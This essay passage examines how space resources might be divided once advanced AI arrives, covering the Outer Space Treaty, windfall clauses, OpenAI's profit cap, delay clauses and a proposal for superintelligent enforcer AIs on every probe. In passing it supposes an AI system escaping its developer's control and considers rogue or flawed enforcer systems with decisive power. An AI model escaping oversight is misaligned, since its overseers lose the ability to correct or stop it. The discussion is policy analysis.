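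Another clause in the July draft comes closer to the Lockean proviso than anything in the Outer Space Treaty. It asks states to give "due regard" to the interests of countries that cannot yet mine in space "but may wish to do so in the future". This resembles the more demanding baseline for Nozick's proviso, which also counts the opportunities people would later have had. But the treaty already requires "due regard" for other states' interests, and as Byers and Boley note, nobody knows how much care that demands.

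The United States still rejects the idea that space is a legal commons. On 3 November 2026, President Trump proclaimed that space is "the province of all humans" and is open to a permanent American presence, consistent with the country's international obligations. In Smith (2026), *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, Scott Pace, a former executive secretary of the National Space Council, says that the phrase fits the Outer Space Treaty but does not make space a global commons in law.

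### Locke on the Moon

In a 2022 paper for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, the philosopher Rebecca Lowe made a Lockean case for letting people hold plots of land on the Moon. Plot holders would pay rent, which could help satisfy the proviso if it compensated people who arrived too late for a good plot. But governments would have to change the treaty before they could hand out plots, except on the narrowest reading of Article II.

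Milligan had objected to this kind of argument a decade earlier. He allows that mixing labour with lunar soil may help decide who owns what once private property exists on the Moon, but he denies that it justifies creating the institution of private property there. He makes the point only briefly, and a Lockean would reply that labour creates property before there are any institutions. But that reply doesn't answer Nozick's question of how much land the labour earns.

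Milligan pays more attention to an argument that does not rely on Locke. On this argument, humanity has a duty to survive, which will eventually require settlements beyond Earth. The opportunity to build them may not last, and private investors may pay for them only if they can own what they find. Governments should therefore recognise property rights in asteroids, and eventually in moons and planets.

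Milligan accepts the duty but thinks it can conflict with others, such as the duty to live more justly on Earth, and so can be outweighed. Licences to extract minerals might attract enough investment without any ownership of land, although he suspects investors would want something they could sell. In either case, the argument supports only the rights needed to attract investment, which may be far fewer than a first mover would like to claim.

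The proviso is already hard to apply on the Moon. Ice survives in polar craters that sunlight never reaches, while some crater rims have almost constant sunlight for power. In a 2021 paper on concentrated lunar resources, the astronomer Martin Elvis, with Alanna Krolikowski and Tony Milligan, found that there are typically fewer than ten key sites of each type, each a few kilometres across. The "Peaks of Eternal Light", which get the most sun, cover about one of the Moon's 38 million square kilometres. The first arrivals could take all of these peaks and still leave more than 99.99999% of the surface to everyone else.

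They could do this without claiming to own anything. In a 2016 paper, the same three researchers imagined a solar telescope on one of the peaks. Visitors would disturb it, so its operators could ask others to stay away, and the country that put it there would effectively hold the peak. The Artemis Accords allow for "safety zones" around operations, which could have a similar effect.

So "enough and as good" can fail even when almost everything remains, if others can no longer get the kind of thing that someone took. The same could happen on a larger scale, because the Sun is the only star within reach of anybody's first factories, even though there are billions of galaxies.

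### A first mover under the treaty

Suppose a firm with an American licence mines the whole of an asteroid such as Bennu, which is about 500 metres wide. On the American reading, the firm owns each tonne as soon as it is extracted, so it ends up owning all of Bennu's material without ever having owned the asteroid itself. Other countries lose access to every area of the asteroid, because none remains. If anything counts as appropriation "by means of use", consuming an entire asteroid does.

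The treaty does not define "celestial body", so the firm could reply that a small asteroid is more like a loose stone than a territory, and that more than a million others remain. This reply is fair for one asteroid but gets weaker with each one the firm consumes. The July 2025 draft by Freeland and Ahmed had a clause against "the destruction of a celestial body", but delegations had no common understanding on that either.

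Surrounding the Sun with collectors is harder to classify. Under Article VIII, putting an object in space does not change who owns it, so the firm would keep its collectors. Sunlight is neither land nor ore, and satellites have used it for power since 1958. The July draft had a phrase excluding solar energy from "space resources", in brackets because states had not agreed on it. With that exclusion, the principles would not cover by far the largest source of energy in the solar system.

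A swarm of collectors could let through the tiny fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth and still absorb nearly all the rest. Its owner would occupy most of the useful space around the Sun, and Article II of the Outer Space Treaty also prohibits appropriation by "occupation". It seems reasonable to call a million collectors "use" and a complete swarm "appropriation", but the treaty doesn't define where use becomes appropriation.

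If an American company runs the AI system that builds all this, Article VI makes the United States responsible for the work and requires it to supervise the company. Article VII also makes a state liable for damage caused by objects it launches. Self-copying machines make both rules harder to apply. Article VII may not cover a probe that another probe built from asteroid ore, because nobody launched it. Close supervision also becomes impossible at interstellar distances, because an instruction takes ten years to reach a star ten light years away and the reply takes another ten.

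If an AI system escaped its developer, it would also be unclear which state had to supervise it, because Article VI assigns supervision to "the appropriate State" without defining the term. The best candidate is the state whose company built or launched the system, since otherwise a government could escape responsibility for the system by losing control of it.

A state can withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice under Article XVI. If its solar collectors doubled in number every month, it would have about 4,000 times as many by the time its withdrawal took effect. Many lawyers think the ban on appropriation would still bind it as customary law, but no court could force it to appear. Saudi Arabia withdrew from another space treaty, the Moon Agreement, in 2024, after signing the Artemis Accords.

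A first mover with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the treaty. Before anyone has such an advantage, the treaty is most useful against companies, which need licences that governments can still refuse. It can also prompt the early resistance against a state that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for, but only if the rule is clear. In The Harvard Crimson's *Space Law Expert Calls 1967 Treaty Too Vague for Modern Moon Race* (2026), however, the space lawyer Michelle Hanlon argues that the treaty is too vague to settle even disputes over lunar territory. With a rule that vague, a state could gradually take the asteroid belt while continuing to describe what it was doing as mining.

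## Proposals for dividing the resources of space

The Outer Space Treaty restricts how states may take resources in space, but it contains no rule for dividing them. Several people have proposed such rules, mostly with advanced AI in mind. The simplest proposal is for AI developers to promise in advance to share what they gain.

### Promises by developers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle": people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. He hoped that researchers and companies would adopt it voluntarily and that governments would later make it law. The principle does not specify how to divide the benefits. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, a later paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, gives three criteria for allocation. Everyone alive at the transition to superintelligence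 should get some of the benefit, because everyone bears some of the risk. Society should meet goals that few people object to and that require only a tiny fraction of total resources, such as a basic income for all. The transition should not concentrate or redistribute wealth far beyond what people accept today.

A first mover could meet the first two criteria by giving away only 1% of the 10 billion reachable galaxies. That 1% would provide one galaxy for every 80 people, or more than a billion stars per person. This division would fail the third criterion, since nobody today owns close to 99% of the world's wealth.

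A windfall clause would turn the principle into a contract. Bostrom suggested the idea in 2014, and Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI developer promises to give away a large share of any profits so big that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. If the clause covered half of all profits above 1% of world output, a firm whose profits reached 5% would owe 2% of world output, and a firm below 1% would owe nothing. Signing costs little while such profits look unlikely, and it earns the firm goodwill.

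A firm rich enough to owe the money may be too powerful for any court to collect it. Supporters can answer that the firm signs while courts still have power over it, and that it could build the promise into its AI systems before they become powerful. The clause would also have to cover assets as well as profits, because a firm that kept its galaxies without selling anything from them would make no profit and might owe nothing.

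OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once had something close to a windfall clause. From 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and it expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the caps would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A restructuring in October 2025 replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also kept the power to appoint the board.

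The change matters most if profits are enormous, which is the case the cap was designed for. Suppose investors had put in $100 billion and the company paid out $1,000 trillion, about twice the world's present wealth. With a cap of 100 times, investors would have received at most $10 trillion, leaving at least 99% for the nonprofit. With ordinary shares, the foundation gets about a quarter, plus whatever the extra right brings and minus any dilution. The promise cost little when huge profits seemed remote, but it became expensive once investors began to take them seriously, and OpenAI was able to renegotiate it.

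The AI company Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. According to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026), the fund starts with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Like a windfall clause, the fund could give away a larger share of the company as its value rises, but the board doesn't have to add anything. Diamandis calculates that this fund and a gift of SpaceX shares to American children are together worth about two days of American pay.

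Bostrom has since proposed a different model, in which companies develop AGI under government rules while people all over the world buy shares in them (*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, 2025). The gains go to investors, whose claims ordinary company law protects. People with no savings would get nothing, which fails the test of benefit for everyone. Governments could buy shares on their citizens' behalf, and Bostrom leaves room for further international agreements, but the fairness of the result would then depend on those additions.

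### Delaying the large claims

Another approach is to delay dividing space's resources until people know more. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), William MacAskill proposes limits on early claims, because he expects that by default whoever seizes resources in space will keep them. Governments could ban the ownership of certain kinds or quantities of resources, or require international approval before anyone uses them. The limits might also take effect only under certain conditions, such as when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, so that they would not affect today's companies.

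MacAskill also wants major new laws to expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless legislators renew them. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought these into force four years after that. Countries other than the United States were more willing to join because the first terms were temporary. Twenty years may be too long if AI systems think much faster than people, since a system running at a hundred times human speed would do 2,000 years' worth of human thinking in that time. MacAskill therefore suggests laws could instead expire after a set amount of computation.

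MacAskill's most specific suggestion is a clause in new space laws and treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. A variant would allow scientific probes if others could verify their purpose. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, because hardly anyone in government expects to need it within 10 to 30 years.

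A 20-year delay would put perhaps only a hundred of the 10 billion reachable galaxies out of reach. However, *Space governance*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that a serious delay may need more international agreement than is feasible, because companies want profits and governments fear that a rival will dominate space. It considers agreeing on rules in advance, including rules for allocating property, especially promising. American policy also currently favours expansion. According to *Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"*, the November 2026 proclamation looks forward to Americans settling the solar system "and beyond".

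MacAskill's clause avoids part of this problem, since nobody has to give up a mine or a satellite that they could have today. That makes it the easiest clause to pass, but it covers the resources that people will reach last. A first mover could obey it while surrounding the Sun with collectors, and would then have nearly all the energy for launching probes when talks about other stars began. Limits inside the solar system therefore matter more, but they will meet more opposition.

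### Why a leader might accept less

A country that expects to win will share only if it sees some advantage in doing so. MacAskill argues that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. Whether he is right depends on how much the country values additional galaxies.

Suppose the resources to be divided are the 10 billion reachable galaxies. A guaranteed 80% share is 8 billion galaxies, and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning them all also yields 8 billion on average. A leader who values the last galaxy as much as the first has no reason to prefer either. Now suppose that value rises with the square root of the number of galaxies, so that each one adds less than the one before. The guaranteed share is then worth √8,000,000,000, or about 89,400, while the gamble is worth 0.8 × √10,000,000,000, or 80,000. A leader with these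 values would prefer any guaranteed share above 64% to the gamble.

A rival with a 20% chance of winning and the same square-root values would accept any certain share above 4%. Both sides therefore prefer a deal to a race if the leader gets between 64% and 96%. For most people's private purposes, the value of extra resources probably falls off much faster than a square root implies, since it is hard to think of a personal use for a second billion galaxies. But a utilitarian who wanted to fill space with happy lives might value every galaxy equally, and so might an AI system built to maximise some quantity.

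Even the leader should prefer the deal if racing is dangerous. If the race has a 5% chance of ending in a disaster that leaves nothing for either side, the leader's chance of getting everything falls from 80% to 76%, which is worse than a guaranteed 80% share.

Overconfidence or a lack of trust could still prevent a deal. If both sides believe they have an 80% chance of winning, each will want at least 64% of the resources, even if it values them by the square root of its share, and the two shares would add up to 128%. The sides may also struggle to trust each other because the winner could take back what it promised. MacAskill suggests that China might let the United States develop superintelligence first if it could verify American commitments to share the benefits and respect Chinese sovereignty. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance*, Parrack and Davidson discuss how an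 American lead in launches could also affect such a bargain, even without a race in space. A deal that satisfies the countries that could have won the race might still leave nothing for the others.

### A share for every person

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has a plan for space that would include everybody. Its scenario *AI 2040* (2026) describes what the group thinks governments should do, rather than what it expects them to do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The group put its ideas about space in an epilogue and a supplement. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group feared policymakers in Washington would "get weirded out" by a discussion of which auctions should decide who gets how many galaxies.

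Under the plan, people would receive claims to space resources and could sell them, possibly after a waiting period. Advanced AI systems would help protect the claims and enforce a few universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture. One option is to release the resources in stages, with a tenth now, a tenth in a century, a tenth in a millennium and so on. Another option is to reserve a tenth for people who acted altruistically before the division.

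Critics object that if people can sell their claims, the rich will end up with most of the galaxies. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the 1990s. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled much of the country's industry. The critics also argue that this inequality would matter even if everyone were rich by today's standards. If a person can turn matter and energy into more years of life, someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one.

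How many shares the rich could buy depends on the price. Average wealth is about $60,000 per person. If all the claims together were worth as much as everything else people own, an equal share of 1.25 galaxies would also cost about $60,000, and the rich could buy only some of the shares. But if most people saw little use for a distant galaxy and sold their share for $600, 1% of the world's wealth would be enough to buy every share. Early prices might be low, because sellers who need money now would face buyers who can wait. People might also sell because they could not reach their galaxies without cheap energy. Even at five cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy to send a 10-gram probe at 99% of the speed of light would cost about $76 million.

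One remedy is to ban sales of the shares, loans against them, and very long leases. The law already stops people from selling their organs or themselves. A ban would block trades that benefit both sides, such as one between someone who wants a galaxy and someone who would rather have a longer life on Earth now. Supporters of the ban reply that owners would still find uses for their shares, at least by mining them and sending the output home. Allowing short leases would keep more of the gains from trade, since an owner could earn money from a galaxy without permanently losing it.

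A second remedy is to allocate only the resources within 1,000 light years of Earth now and leave each further shell of 1,000 light years to a later round. This is far more cautious than releasing a tenth of the endowment at a time, since a tenth is a billion galaxies and the first shell holds roughly ten million stars, or one for every 800 people. Nearly all of the endowment would remain available to people not yet born, and each round could correct mistakes in the one before. But anyone who could copy themselves would have a reason to do so before the next round, since each copy could claim a share. Organisers could count all copies of a person as one claimant, though they would then have to decide when a copy has changed enough to become someone else.

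### How expected rules change behaviour

Any plan for dividing the resources of space affects people long before the resources are divided, because people adjust to the rule they expect. Landymore (2026) reports in *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who founded the investment firm Situational Awareness, said he was saving to buy galaxies. Saving is fairly harmless, but if people expect resources to go to whoever controls the most powerful AI, developers have a reason to divert effort from making AI safe to gaining control.

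Equal shares remove the incentive to grab resources but create a weaker incentive to have as many people as possible who share one's ideals. An AI system that gave resources to whoever would do the most good with them would reward neither grabbing nor helpful behaviour, and people alive today might reject it.

Rewarding those who did the most good can encourage reckless gambles, even though it seems to give the best incentives. Suppose a developer can act alone, with a 90% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of saving the world. If it stands aside, the chance of catastrophe is 85%, with a 15% chance that someone else saves the world. Standing aside is better for everyone, but the developer collects a large reward only if it saves the world itself, and nobody can punish it after a catastrophe. An ambitious developer may therefore prefer to act. Judges could reduce this problem by rewarding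 people for what they could reasonably have expected their actions to achieve, and by capping the prize. With a low enough cap, the person who saved the world would get little more than each of the many who helped.

### An enforcer on every probe

Any division needs someone to stop people from taking what belongs to others. Punishing them afterwards does not work between galaxies. If a settler in Andromeda broke an agreement with someone on Earth, the news would take more than two million years to arrive, and the settler's neighbours might prefer to strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to others.

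Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops a solution that the *AI 2040* supplement mentions in passing. Every probe that leaves the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a minimal code. The name comes from Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only protects people and their property. The AI would keep a decisive strategic advantage in its colony, monitor large factories and computing, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. The code would ban seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on an astronomical scale, and doing anything that could destroy the universe. Settlers could otherwise govern themselves as they liked.

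The last two bans cover harms that good defences cannot prevent, because a settlement that is safe from invasion can still suffer from what a distant neighbour does. For example, physics might allow someone to trigger a collapse of empty space that spreads at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether this is possible. But if people settled all 10^21 reachable stars and one star system in a billion ever went badly wrong, a trillion systems would do so.

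Forethought worries that the enforcers could lock in a bad code. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could end moral progress, but if it is too easy to change, someone will change it for their own benefit. The proposal lets the enforcers accept updates from a legitimate authority, such as a vote of everyone, but collecting votes from even nearby galaxies would take millions of years. The founders would therefore have great power over what came later. Forethought replies that people should settle the code only after long reflection, and that other ways of preventing a catastrophe would probably leave settlers less freedom.

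Its other main concern is that identical enforcers could all share one flaw. Using many designs reduces only some of the danger. Suppose each design has an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw. If every enforcer has the same design, there is a 1% chance that they all fail. With 100 designs, total failure is almost impossible, but there is a 63% chance that at least one design fails. Using 100 designs is much safer if a failure harms only the region where it happens, but one carefully tested design is better if a single rogue system could destroy everything.

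The surveillance would be extensive, and Forethought would not trust any present government with it. It would probably oppose the plan unless engineers could guarantee that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. It also suggests that the enforcers could switch themselves off once cosmic expansion has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another, although this would leave nobody to prevent astronomical suffering within a galaxy.

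The plan also has to start before anyone launches an interstellar probe. Nobody could catch a probe that left without an enforcer, and its descendants could settle galaxies where no code applied. Somebody must therefore control every launch site in the solar system from the start. If that is one country or company, it could also write the code.
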